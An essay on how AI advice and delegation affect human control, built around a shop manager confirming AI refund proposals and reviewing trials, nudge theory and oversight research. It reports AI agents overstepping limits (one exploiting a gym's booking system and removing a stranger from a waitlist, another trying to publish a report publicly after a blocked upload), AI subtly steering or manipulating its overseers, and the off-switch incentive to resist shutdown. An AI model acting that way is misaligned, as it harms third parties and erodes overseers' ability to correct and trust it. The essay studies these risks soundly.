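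The tendency can come from training. Suppose a developer scores the AI on customer ratings and counts each refused proposal as a failure. Larger refunds please customers, so the best-scoring proposals will be the largest refunds that managers don't refuse. The AI could learn to propose £70 even if nobody intended it.

It can also come from the company that made the underlying model. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, compared versions of Meta's Llama before and after alignment training, which adjusts a model to follow values the developer chooses. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change. Leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so. Training also changed whose interests the model put first, but didn't make it neutral. Park concludes that a business can't fully undo such leanings with better prompts, and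 that a system which proposes the options can gain real authority even if managers still sign off. Park's scenarios were about high-stakes business choices, though, and a plain instruction about pans may be much easier for a model to follow.

Another assumption is that the manager knows what she is choosing between. Rosenthal (2012) wrote in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Lupia (1992) studied voters who know more about the fallback than about the new proposal and aren't sure what the proposer wants. The manager understands the fallback, a £10 voucher, but she learns about the dent from a file the AI prepared. If the AI's summary of the damage makes £60 seem right to her, she will accept anything up to £110. The AI can then propose £90 without being constrained by her veto.

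A well-trained assistant might propose £40, in which case she would lose nothing, whatever the fallback and whether or not she could edit the proposal. Many assistants probably come close to this on ordinary claims, since their developers want them to be useful. We can't confirm this from the approval rate, because she also approves £70.

To find out, the shop could have her write down the right refund for 50 old claims before she sees any proposal, since seeing one might change her answer. It could then run the same claims through the AI twice, telling it in the first run that a refusal leads to a £10 voucher and in the second that it leads to a £25 voucher. Romer and Rosenthal suggested a similar test for schools. In Oregon, a district's fallback budget depended on a figure from 1916, and they predicted that districts with a low fallback would now spend more than otherwise similar districts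 with a higher one.

| How the AI behaves | Her own figure | Proposal with a £10 voucher | Proposal with a £25 voucher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes what she would choose | £40 | £40 | £40 |
| Leans towards larger refunds | £40 | £60 | £60, which she would refuse |
| Proposes the most she will accept | £40 | £70 | £55 |

The owner should compare the figures for different groups of customers as well as overall. If the AI proposes £20 too much for people who write angry letters and £20 too little for people who write polite ones, its average could still match the manager's.

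## Does the AI's advice settle the answer before the person gives it?

A manager who can edit the AI's proposal for the dented pans can change £70 to £40 instead of only approving or rejecting it. That helps her only if she still wants £40 after reading the AI's argument for £70. If the AI persuades her that £70 is fair, she will approve it even though she could change it.

### Fifty analysts and a coin

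Experts who work with an AI agent usually have more freedom than the manager. They can question it, tell it to do something else or do the work themselves. According to Anthropic's post *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the usual assumption is that the agent does the work and offers advice while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomized trial, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind that post.

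Fifty analysts with experience in causal inference (working out from data what causes what) spent about an hour working with the coding agent Claude Code. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to extend or end the programme. They made four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. For example, they could measure productivity by the crop per hectare or by the crop per dollar of operating costs. A farm that grows more by buying a lot of fertilizer looks more productive by the hectare than by the dollar.

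In Cornelißen (2026), *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, not to distort the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts didn't know about the coin flip, and none guessed it.

They chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Chance alone would have produced 50%, because an analyst who ignored the agent would still agree with a coin half the time. This also gives a way to estimate how many decisions the coin settled. Let *s* be the share of decisions in which the analyst would have chosen whatever the agent favoured. In the rest, the analyst's choice was fixed and matched the coin half the time:

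*s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 0.86, so *s* = 0.72

By this estimate, the coin determined about 72% of the decisions, and the analysts would have chosen the same option either way in the other 28%. This assumes that nobody picked an option because the agent opposed it. Herdağdelen and colleagues' own estimate of the effect is also 72 percentage points.

The table applies the same calculation to each decision. The options come from a diagram described in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), and the rates of agreement come from a news report on the trial, Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

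| Decision | Options | Chose the agent's option | Settled by the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop per hectare, or per dollar of costs | 92% | 84% |
| Weight of each farm | By how much it produces, or all equal | 90% | 80% |
| Method of comparison | Adjusted levels, or changes over time | 82% | 64% |
| Farms covered | All members, or only those enrolled | 81% | 62% |

Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that when analysts stated a preference before the agent argued for anything, they switched in 60% of cases if the agent then disagreed and 6% if it agreed. The 6% serves as a baseline, since people sometimes change their minds without any pressure. The 60% probably rests on few cases, though. Cornelißen reports that the agent declared its side first in 77% of the 200 decisions, so an analyst could have spoken first in at most about 46,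 and the agent would have disagreed in roughly half of those. The gap is still far too large to put down to chance.

More often, the analysts stated no view that the agent could change. In 39% of decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

Participants later remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the AI agent's. Yet when they justified their choices, 77% of them repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had swayed people who felt the recommendation was theirs about as much as those who credited the agent with the leading role.

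The analysts weren't necessarily hiding anything. People asked to justify a choice normally give their reasons, and they can do that without saying who suggested them. But a reader of these justifications would think that fifty people had each reached their own view. The shop's owner would have the same trouble if the manager wrote "dent stops the lid closing" next to an approval, because the manager might have spotted that in the photograph or copied it from the proposal.

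### From the method to the recommendation

A coin flip also determined which final recommendation the agent favoured, but this had much less effect. When the agent favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. In the main analysis, which adjusted for the analysts' characteristics, the effect was 17 percentage points with a p-value of 0.069, above the usual threshold of 0.05. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the unadjusted p-value was 0.037 and that both tests were one-tailed, meaning that they tested only for an effect in the expected direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double both p-values, putting both above 0.05, so this is weak evidence that the agent's final recommendation changed anyone's answer.

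By then, however, the analysts may have had little left to decide. They now had an estimate, shaped partly by their earlier decisions, to compare with the task's threshold of a 3–4% rise in productivity. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the four coin flips about method to predict whether each analyst would recommend extending or ending the programme, and were right 82% of the time. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The accuracy could well be lower in a new group, but the coin flips could plausibly influence the recommendation by changing the estimate.

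Suppose the shop's policy is to refund half the price of any item that has lost more than a quarter of its value. Replacing the dented pan would cost £30, but the dent lowers the £100 set's resale value by only £15. The customer gets £50 if the AI reports the loss as £30, and nothing if it reports £15. The manager would refuse a proposal that broke the policy, but she applies it correctly in both cases, so whoever chose the measure has already decided whether the customer gets a refund.

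Turner writes that in data analysis, a recommendation can depend on choices the analyst barely considered, even if all the code and calculations are correct. Cornelißen adds that a review that looks only for errors won't find these choices, because they aren't errors.

### How far the result reaches

The researchers gave the agents stronger preferences than they would normally express, so an ordinary agent may have less influence. They used one task with invented data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farm advice, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Because both options were always defensible, the trial can't show how often these analysts would have followed bad advice.

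Another 11 analysts chose to work without an agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, against 65 for those with one, and six of the 11 made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 who used an agent. Mediafax notes that the 11 had less experience on average, so the agent may not explain the difference. Still, if people could keep their judgement independent only by making more mistakes, that would be a real drawback.

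Without the coin flip, the agent still wouldn't be neutral. When the researchers ran one with no assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. In the trial, the coin flip meant that the agent pushed about half the analysts in each direction. In ordinary use, an agent like this would push nearly all of them in the same direction, so a thousand shops with the same refund software might all become more generous, or all become less generous.

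### When the advice is wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, and took the advice from an AI model that got nearly all of them wrong.

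The table shows how often people declined. In the last three experiments, some participants won ten cents for each right answer, lost ten for each wrong one, and neither won nor lost anything for declining.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI | Without AI, money at stake | With AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: AI on request | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b: prepared wrong answers on request | 44% | 3% | | |
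| 2: also asked for confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the stakes each time | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In the second experiment, with no money at stake, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% while average confidence rose from 30 to 76. Having money at stake made people somewhat more careful. They consulted the AI on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 and got 17% right instead of 10%, but they still almost never declined.

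Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain the effect because the advice was bad, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who asks a well-informed friend about a film has a reason to stop saying "I don't know", even if the friend turns out to be wrong. People relied on the AI less once mistakes cost ten cents, which is better evidence of carelessness because it suggests that some of them had been accepting answers they would have doubted with a little more thought.

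The last experiment is closest to the manager's job, because the AI's answer appeared whether or not anyone asked for it. Her equivalent of answering "I don't know" would be asking the customer for another photograph. If she is like these participants, she will do that less often when a definite figure is already on her screen. Her case differs because the AI is usually right about refunds, and she has a file to check it against.

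### The pull of the default

Part of this influence comes from defaults, which work without any argument. A default is what happens if someone doesn't choose, and it can have a large effect even when changing it takes only a moment. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed. When they counted as donors unless they opted out, 82% stayed donors. When they had to choose with no default, 79% agreed.

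The figure for people with no default suggests that the opt-out version left most people where they would have put themselves, and that the opt-in version changed the result. So a default can change many people's answers without taking them further from what they want. Johnson and Goldstein also compared countries, and found that 12% of Germans had consented under an opt-in rule, while nearly all Austrians counted as consenting under an opt-out rule. But Austrians who have never thought about the matter also count as donors, so that comparison is weaker evidence of what people want.

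In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found a similar pattern at an American company that began enrolling new staff in its pension plan automatically. Participation was 86%, compared with 49% among employees hired shortly before the change. Many of the new members also kept the company's default contribution and fund, which few earlier employees had chosen.

Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, roughly enough to raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to 75%. The effect varied widely between studies. Such averages may also be too high, because journals are more likely to publish positive results. Maier and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in a larger collection of studies of nudges, which include defaults, and found no evidence of an effect on average.

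Most refund screens have a default amount already filled in. Under a timed override, the whole payment is a default, because it goes through unless the person stops it in time.

### Reasons, frames and manipulation

An AI can change what the manager wants in ways that leave her with very different amounts of control. For example, it might say that the dent stops the lid from closing. She can check this in the photograph, and she will disregard it if it's false. The AI has given her a reason, and her decision still depends on whether that reason is good.

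Framing changes how someone sees a choice without giving her new facts. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. The safer response was chosen by 72% of people when it was described as saving 200 people, but by 22% when it was described as leaving 400 to die. The manager might likewise pay more for pans that have "lost 30% of their value" than for pans that have "kept 70%".

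Experience doesn't reliably protect people from this influence. The Transmitter describes a study in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The agents, who averaged seven to nine years in the job, relied on those prices as heavily as students did. The students admitted it, but most of the agents insisted they had used the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. Like the analysts, they gave reasons without mentioning what had influenced them. But the analysts' reasons probably did help to persuade them, whereas the estate agents seem to have come up with theirs after the price had influenced them.

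Manipulation is harder to define. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, counts an influence as manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) emphasize that manipulation is hidden. An AI that learned to send its most generous proposals at half past four, when the manager is tired, would be manipulating her on either view, if software without intentions can manipulate anyone. The agents in the trial are a less clear case. They gave the analysts honest reasons to consider, but the coin was hidden from the analysts, many of whom would surely have wanted to know about it.

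Most of the philosophical debate about influence that falls between giving people reasons and manipulating them concerns nudges. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term in *Nudge* (2008) for a way of presenting choices that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level is nudging its customers. They argue that some such influence is unavoidable, since the cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and that it might as well be something good for customers, who remain free to choose something else.

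Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010) reply that people can lose some control over their choices even if every option stays open. If a nudge works by exploiting a flaw in how people decide, their choice partly reflects the designer's tactics, not only their own assessment of the options. Rational persuasion doesn't have this effect. On this view, a manager who accepts £70 because the box already says £70 has less control than one who accepts it because of the lid, though both could have typed £40.

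Neil Levy (2019) defends nudges by arguing that many of them give people reasons. A default can be an implicit recommendation, and it's rational to take a recommendation from someone who probably knows. There is evidence that people read defaults this way. If Levy is right, the manager who leaves the £70 alone is taking advice, much as she would from an experienced colleague. But this defence depends on the default carrying some information, and a number chosen by coin toss, which carries none, would look the same on her screen.

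Telling people about a nudge may not stop it from influencing them. George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) warned people that a form about their end-of-life care contained a default that might influence them, and the default still did.

### A good argument chosen by a coin

TecnoAndroid disputes the most pessimistic reading of the trial, arguing that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't in itself mean giving up intellectual autonomy. This is surely right, since a person whom no argument could move would be stubborn rather than independent. An analyst who measured the crop per dollar because farmers have to cover their costs had a good reason for doing so.

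But if the coin had landed the other way, the same analyst would probably have measured the crop per hectare, perhaps because costs swing with the price of fuel, which is also a good reason. Her choice depended on the argument she heard, and the coin determined which argument that was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking test is whether a decision would change if the relevant reasons changed. Her decision would probably have changed with the coin, even though the relevant reasons stayed the same.

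Although both options were defensible, tossing a coin would be a poor way to choose between them, because they could lead to opposite recommendations about the programme. An analyst who cares more about farmers' incomes than their harvests has a reason to prefer one of them. She may never have considered that reason, because the agent rarely explained why a competent person might choose differently.

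The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed something similar about himself. He studied at Oxford, where most philosophers accepted a certain distinction between kinds of truth, and realised that he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard, where its leading critic taught. If accidents like this take away people's control over their beliefs, hardly anyone has ever had much. An AI's advice may reduce that control no more than where a person went to university does.

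The AI's influence is worse than a university's in two respects. Cohen knew Harvard's arguments and could test his view against them, but most of the analysts saw arguments for only one side. Graduates also argue with each other because their universities differ, whereas people who use an AI that leans the same way in nine runs out of ten have little to argue about.

A commercial refund assistant's training determines which option it argues for. If it tends to recommend replacements because customers with broken kettles mostly want a working kettle, the manager who follows it is taking good advice. But if it tends to recommend refunds because of some quirk in how the developer scored it during training, its advice is as arbitrary as a coin toss. The manager can't tell from the argument on her screen whether the advice has a good basis, since a capable AI can argue well for either option.

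If the manager followed the AI as often as the analysts did, the AI's preference would decide about 144 of the 200 claims a month where the customer would be equally happy with a £40 refund or a £15 replacement. The shop would then pay £3,600 more a month with an AI that favours refunds than with one that favours replacements.

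## Is handing over routine decisions a loss of agency or a use of it?

Suppose the manager learns that the AI's preference settles most of her refund-or-replacement claims, and she doesn't mind because she bought the software to avoid thinking about kettle claims. It would be odd to tell her that she has lost control of decisions she chose to hand over. But people sometimes hand over more than they meant to, or discover that they no longer make a decision they never agreed to give up.

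### Deciding once instead of a thousand times

People hand over small decisions all the time. They pay the rent by standing order, have an assistant book the dentist, and take the same route to work out of habit. A tenant who doesn't reconsider the rent payment each month hasn't lost control over their life, because they chose to set up the standing order and can cancel it.

In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (2017) gives plans and policies a central role in how people govern themselves over time. A plan settles a question in advance, leaves details to fill in later, and rules out options that conflict with it. If the manager decides in January that the shop pays for cracks but not for wear, each claim in June is mainly a question of whether the damage is a crack or wear.

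On this view, deciding every case afresh isn't the ideal. Bratman discusses Sartre's example of a young man choosing between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, when neither value outweighs the other. If he decides to stay, then changes his mind and leaves, he may be acting on his own values both times, but Bratman thinks he governs himself less over time than if he had stuck to his first decision. A manager torn between generosity and thrift might likewise refund a worn kettle on Monday and refuse to refund one on Tuesday, each time for a reason she believes in. She would make every decision herself but have no refund policy. An AI that applied her January rule might give her more control over the month than deciding each case herself did.

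It would also save her time. If she spent three hours a month on the rules and a minute each on a sample of 100 decisions, she would save about 12 of the 17 hours she spends confirming decisions. She could use that time to find out why one supplier keeps sending dented pans. A manager who confirms all 1,000 decisions without reading them still has the work of clicking through them, even though she has left the judgement to the AI.

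Bratman's account also limits what counts as governing oneself. Ulysses tied himself to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. Bratman calls this self-management rather than self-governance, because the ropes prevent Ulysses from governing himself while the sirens call. A manager who signs a two-year contract under which she can't change the refund rules is in the same position from the day she disagrees with them.

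Bratman is writing about people who carry out their own plans, so his account applies less directly to software. When someone follows her own plan, her earlier intention persists and becomes the one she acts on. When the AI pays a refund in June, the manager may intend nothing more than a click. Whether the refund still carries out her January decision depends on what connects the two, much as it would if an executive had left the work to her staff.

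### Signing what the staff prepare

An executive might sign fifty letters a day that her staff drafted, and send back one a month. Most people would still say she runs the department.

Bratman's theory of acting together helps explain why. In his basic cases, each person intends the joint activity and intends it to happen partly through the other's intentions. Their detailed plans fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between them. A good clerk who drafts a reply to a customer tries to write what the executive would want. The executive knows this, and the clerk knows that she does.

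The manager can learn less about her software's reasons than about a clerk's. If she asks a clerk why he proposed £70 for the pans, he may admit that he felt sorry for the customer. The AI will answer too, probably more fluently, but the agent in the trial with fifty analysts argued competently for whichever option a coin toss had selected. A good argument for £70 on this set of pans doesn't tell her why the AI tends to propose larger refunds in general.

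A clerk also picks up the norms of the work. After two years in the shop, he knows without a written rule not to ask a widower for the receipt for his late wife's hairdryer. An AI that has learned from a vast amount of human writing may well know this too. But the manager has less basis for guessing which unwritten rules it follows, because one sign of good sense tends to come with others in people and may not in an AI.

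A clerk who pads refunds to avoid arguments can also be blamed and lose his job, which gives him a reason to be careful when nobody is looking. Software has no job to lose, though its developer might lose a customer over the same fault.

Even so, staff hide mistakes, do favours for friends and influence a busy boss by choosing what goes in the file. The owner can also rerun 1,000 old claims through the software overnight, a test no clerk would accept. The shop could come to trust software as an executive trusts staff, but it would have to rely on tests instead of conversation and the occasional reprimand.

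Sensible deference can depend on safeguards, as it does in medicine. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) points out that a doctor controls both a patient's access to treatment and much of what she understands about her own health, and so could disempower her. Whether that happens depends on the doctor acting in what the patient considers her best interest, and medical institutions train doctors in ethics because they recognise the risk. Someone who defers to an AI adviser may have no comparable protection.

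### A policy nobody chose

In the 1950s, a passenger railway was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca, New York, in all weathers. It was slow and uncomfortable, so people travelled by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway lost money and closed the line in May 1959. This dismayed people even though they had mostly stopped using it. Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell, used the case in his 1966 essay *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, which Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes. Kahn argued that if a hundred customers each make a small choice, their choices may add up to a large decision that they would have voted against if asked.

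Refunds can add up in the same way. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 1,000 of the month's proposals are payments, and that the AI sets each one £3 higher than the manager would. When she refuses a proposal, a clerk spends ten minutes reworking the claim, which costs £3 in wages. Refusing a £43 refund to get a £40 one therefore saves nothing, so she is right to approve each one. But by the end of the month the shop has paid out an extra £3,000. If the ten harmful proposals are worth £40 each, they cost £400 even if she misses them all. The overpayments therefore cost more than seven times as much as the frauds and blunders that the confirmation step is meant to catch.

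She probably wouldn't notice it either. Suppose her own figure for a claim typically differs from the AI's by £10 or so in either direction, because fair refunds are hard to pin down. She couldn't distinguish a £3 gap on one kettle from that normal variation. Averaged over 100 claims, the random differences would shrink to about £1, and the £3 would stand out. She could then save £3,000 a month by spending an hour correcting the AI's instructions. The confirmation screen never offers her that choice, because it covers only one refund at a time.

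Kahn's story has limits as a comparison. The people of Ithaca were dismayed to lose their trains, but they might not have paid enough to keep them. Kahn claimed only that customers wouldn't necessarily have voted for the result. The manager is also better placed than the passengers, who had no easy way to decide together. She can settle the large question herself as soon as someone shows her the total. She might decide that £3,000 is a fair price for goodwill, in which case the shop would spend the same amount as before, but by her choice.

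She may also have been biased before the shop bought the AI. A soft-hearted manager could easily have overpaid by £3 for years out of habit, without ever choosing that policy. So the argument supports adding up the decisions from time to time, whoever makes them, more than it supports taking them back from the AI.

### Learning from ordinary cases

A second argument that handing over decisions is a loss of agency is that people may lose the skill to make them. Green, who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, describes moral deskilling as losing skill at moral decisions through lack of experience and practice, an idea he credits to the philosopher Shannon Vallor.

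Vallor bases the argument on Aristotle in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013). People become honest by repeatedly telling the truth, at first by following someone who is already honest. With practice they learn whom to tell, when, and how much. Someone who means well but has never practised won't see what a particular situation calls for.

She then applies it to a person with a veto, such as a supervisor who must approve each counter-attack by software that defends a government's computer network. Vallor argues that the supervisor deserves the authority to overrule the software only if they have become expert at making such decisions themselves, which takes repeated practice and correction. If the software makes all the decisions, it is hard to see how anyone would get that practice.

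Deciding refunds involves small moral judgments, such as whether to believe a customer who has no proof and whether to treat a rude customer the same as a polite one. The manager learned to make these judgments by deciding claims and getting some of them wrong. Her successor, hired next year, will have the same veto without ever having decided a claim. Beginners learn on the easy, ordinary cases, which are also the ones that seem natural to give to an AI.

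Losing a skill doesn't always disempower someone, though. Sharma and colleagues observe that people with satellite navigation can forget how to steer by the stars without being disempowered. On their account, losing a skill disempowers someone only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on them. Losing her skill would therefore disempower the manager as long as the shop relies on her to refuse bad refunds. If a tested rule refunds unopened parcels and nobody confirms the payments, the shop has much less need for someone who can judge them one by one.

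Vallor accepts that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question and depends on how they use it. Computers have freed many office workers from filing and copying for more demanding work. Her paper contains no measurements, and it concerns the use of military force, where losing judgement does far more harm than it would in a shop. Still, her suggested remedy applies fairly well to the shop. She would automate only the decisions that people consistently get badly wrong, and leave them plenty of practice on the rest. The AI might check whether two different claims use the same photograph, while the manager kept deciding how much a dent is worth.

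### What people hand over in practice

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some idea of how people divide decisions with an AI when they are free to choose. It analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, which approach to take and what would count as finished. They made only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

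This looks like how the executive delegates, and the people who knew most about their task delegated more. A typical instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. Experts' sessions were also more than twice as likely to end in success the researchers could verify, such as code passing its tests. If delegation mainly happened to people who didn't know better, we would expect novices to delegate more.

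However, the agent took the most actions between instructions, about 16 at a time, when it was also making over 80% of the planning decisions. So a long run of unsupervised actions can mean either that someone has said exactly what she wants or that she has let the agent decide that too.

The split between planning and execution is also less certain than the percentages make it look. If an analyst says "let's measure the crop per dollar" just after the agent recommended it, a model reading the transcript could credit the decision to her. The ratings of expertise came from the same transcripts and depended partly on who corrected whom, so a session that went badly might have made its user look like a novice. Anthropic was studying its own product, and it left out sessions where the agent runs without a person taking part, in which people presumably decide least.

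Sharma and colleagues looked more directly for harm by using AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant from mid-December 2025. They count someone as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. For example, a busy person who cares about a forest might ask an AI to write her comment on a plan to clear it, then send the comment even though it doesn't express her view. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm.

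Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might badly distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Roughly 270 conversations (0.018%) showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. Often the user had sent a partner or relative a message that the AI had drafted, and regretted it. The researchers think the true figures are higher, since people who regret following an AI's advice may never tell it.

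The low rate for technical work is weaker evidence about refunds than it seems. The rating scheme classed help with low-stakes or technical tasks as having no potential to distort someone's actions, so it could hardly have found a problem in a single routine decision. The researchers warn that instances that look harmless can compound, but they examined each conversation in isolation, so their method would not have found a £3 lean.

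In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings were well below average only where there were signs that a user had acted, or judged, against their own values, and those signs often included regret. People seem to like being told what to do until they see the results. A manager whose refunds are each £3 too high won't see the result unless someone shows her the total.

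### Who called it routine?

A person who asks an AI agent to "handle my inbox for the week" probably expects it to sort her mail and answer invitations. In *The Interposition Problem*, a proposal on an EU discussion platform, Stefano Valente (2026) imagines the agent deciding that one message is urgent and sending a reply that commits her to a financial arrangement. She authorised the agent but didn't make that decision. She had handed over what she regarded as routine, but the agent determined what that included.

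The same thing can happen to the manager at a smaller scale. She tells the vendor that claims under £50 are routine. A customer writes that her kettle cracked and gave her son an electric shock, and the software files this as "damaged item, £40". The claim is routine by the manager's rule, but she would never have called it routine if she had read the letter. Valente suggests judging what to delegate by whether anyone can undo the action, how much it affects the person, how far it expresses who they are, and whether there is time to review it. The manager could judge very little of this from the price of the kettle.

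Valente would also forbid agents to take some actions on their own, such as submitting legal filings, even with the user's consent. That seems too strict, since people already leave a great deal to lawyers acting under a power of attorney. A person can hand over important matters and still be exercising her agency if she understands what she is handing over and can take it back.

A manager who reads the vendor's refund rules and finds them sensible has made them her own, much as people do with a standard will or a default pension fund they didn't draft. But she read the rules in January, with that month's claims in mind. Bratman's *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) lists people's ability to reflect on their own motives alongside their ability to plan, and a policy that nobody has looked at for two years has drawn only on the ability to plan. If the manager would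 still agree to the rules after seeing what they have cost and whom they have turned away, the refunds still follow her decision. If the rules would surprise her, the refunds stopped following her decision at some point she can't identify.

A vendor can also change which decisions the AI makes without the manager doing anything. Suppose an update raises the limit for automatic refunds from £50 to £200, and she finds out from the bank statement. She had chosen to delegate only refunds up to £50, so the vendor made the decision to delegate the larger ones. Similarly, when Anthropic made its automated check the default in Claude Code, users who knew about the change and kept the setting were choosing to hand over their approvals, but Anthropic made that choice for anyone who never noticed.

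## How can the power to stop the AI lapse?

If a vendor raises the limit for automatic refunds, a manager may not be able to stop a bad payment even though she can switch the software off. She can stop it only if she learns of it, has time to act before the money is beyond recovery, and the system carries out her command. Any of these conditions can fail while the stop button still works. She may also turn off the AI's questions, or keep answering them after she has lost the skill to answer them well.

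### What a working stop needs

Suppose the AI pays refunds without confirmation, and a fault makes it send a wrong payment every ten seconds. The manager notices after twenty minutes and needs five more to find the right setting. By then 150 wrong payments have gone out, and stopping the AI doesn't reverse them. The number of wrong payments is the AI's rate multiplied by the time she takes to notice and react, so if the AI worked ten times faster, she would have to stop it in a tenth of the time to keep the number at 150.

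Some actions become irreversible almost at once. The shop can cancel a store credit, but it may never recover money transferred to a fraudster. Anthropic describes an agent inside the company that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt. If the report had been published, someone could have deleted it a minute later, but not any copies strangers had already made.

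The agent's attempt also shows that a single "no" may block only one route to an outcome. After one route to delivering the report closed, the agent tried another. Similarly, if the manager refuses a £70 refund, the software might send the customer £70 in store credit. This would comply with her decision about the refund, even though she wanted to keep the £70.

Stopping the AI can also do harm. If it has cancelled an order with one supplier but not yet placed it with another, a manager who stops it may be left with no kettles to sell. A manager who knows this will hesitate, and the delay uses up some of the time in which a stop would help.

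ABC News reported a real failure of this kind in Australia on 10 August 2026. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) recounts the case. A man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class, and the assistant exploited a weakness in the gym's software to reserve classes for him months further ahead than the gym normally allows. He then asked it to move him up a waiting list. It found that the booking system let one customer cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list.

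The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, said that the man had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it (ASD, 2026). He may have been able to switch the assistant off throughout, but doing so after the removal would not have helped the stranger, who had the most to lose and no veto. A confirmation step would have helped only if it had told the man about the removal. A prompt such as "Move up the waiting list?" would have sounded harmless, since he had asked for exactly that.

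Axios set the case beside a run of disclosures in 2026 of AI agents acting outside their authorised scope.

### Would a machine have a reason to ask?

A machine with almost any goal may have a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, asked whether a machine could have a reason of its own to leave the switch alone, rather than obeying only because its developers built a reward system that leaves it no choice.

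One model has a person and a robot whose purpose is to do what is best for her, though it isn't sure what that is. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once without asking her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose an action and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts without asking, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks her first and she always judges correctly, she allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Asking is worth 4 more than acting, so the robot has a reason to keep its off switch even without an order to do so.

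People asked to confirm an AI's actions make mistakes. The table repeats the calculation for several kinds of reviewers, including ones who catch 13.6% of bad actions, as Anthropic's testers did.

| Who answers | Good actions approved | Bad actions refused | Average result of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect judge | 100% | 100% | 6.00 |
| Someone like Yan's participants | 94% | 59.6% | 4.02 |
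| Someone who misses most bad actions | 100% | 13.6% | 2.54 |
| Someone who approves everything | 100% | 0% | 2.00 |
| Someone who refuses 1.3% at random | 98.7% | 1.3% | 1.97 |
| Someone who misses most bad actions and refuses a tenth of good ones | 90% | 13.6% | 1.94 |

Acting alone yields 2, so in the last two rows the robot does better for the person by not asking her. If the person approves everything, the robot has no reason to ask or to avoid asking. Her answer is useful only to the extent that it depends on whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a person whose decisions don't depend on this to lightning, which might also switch the robot off but gives it no information about the action.

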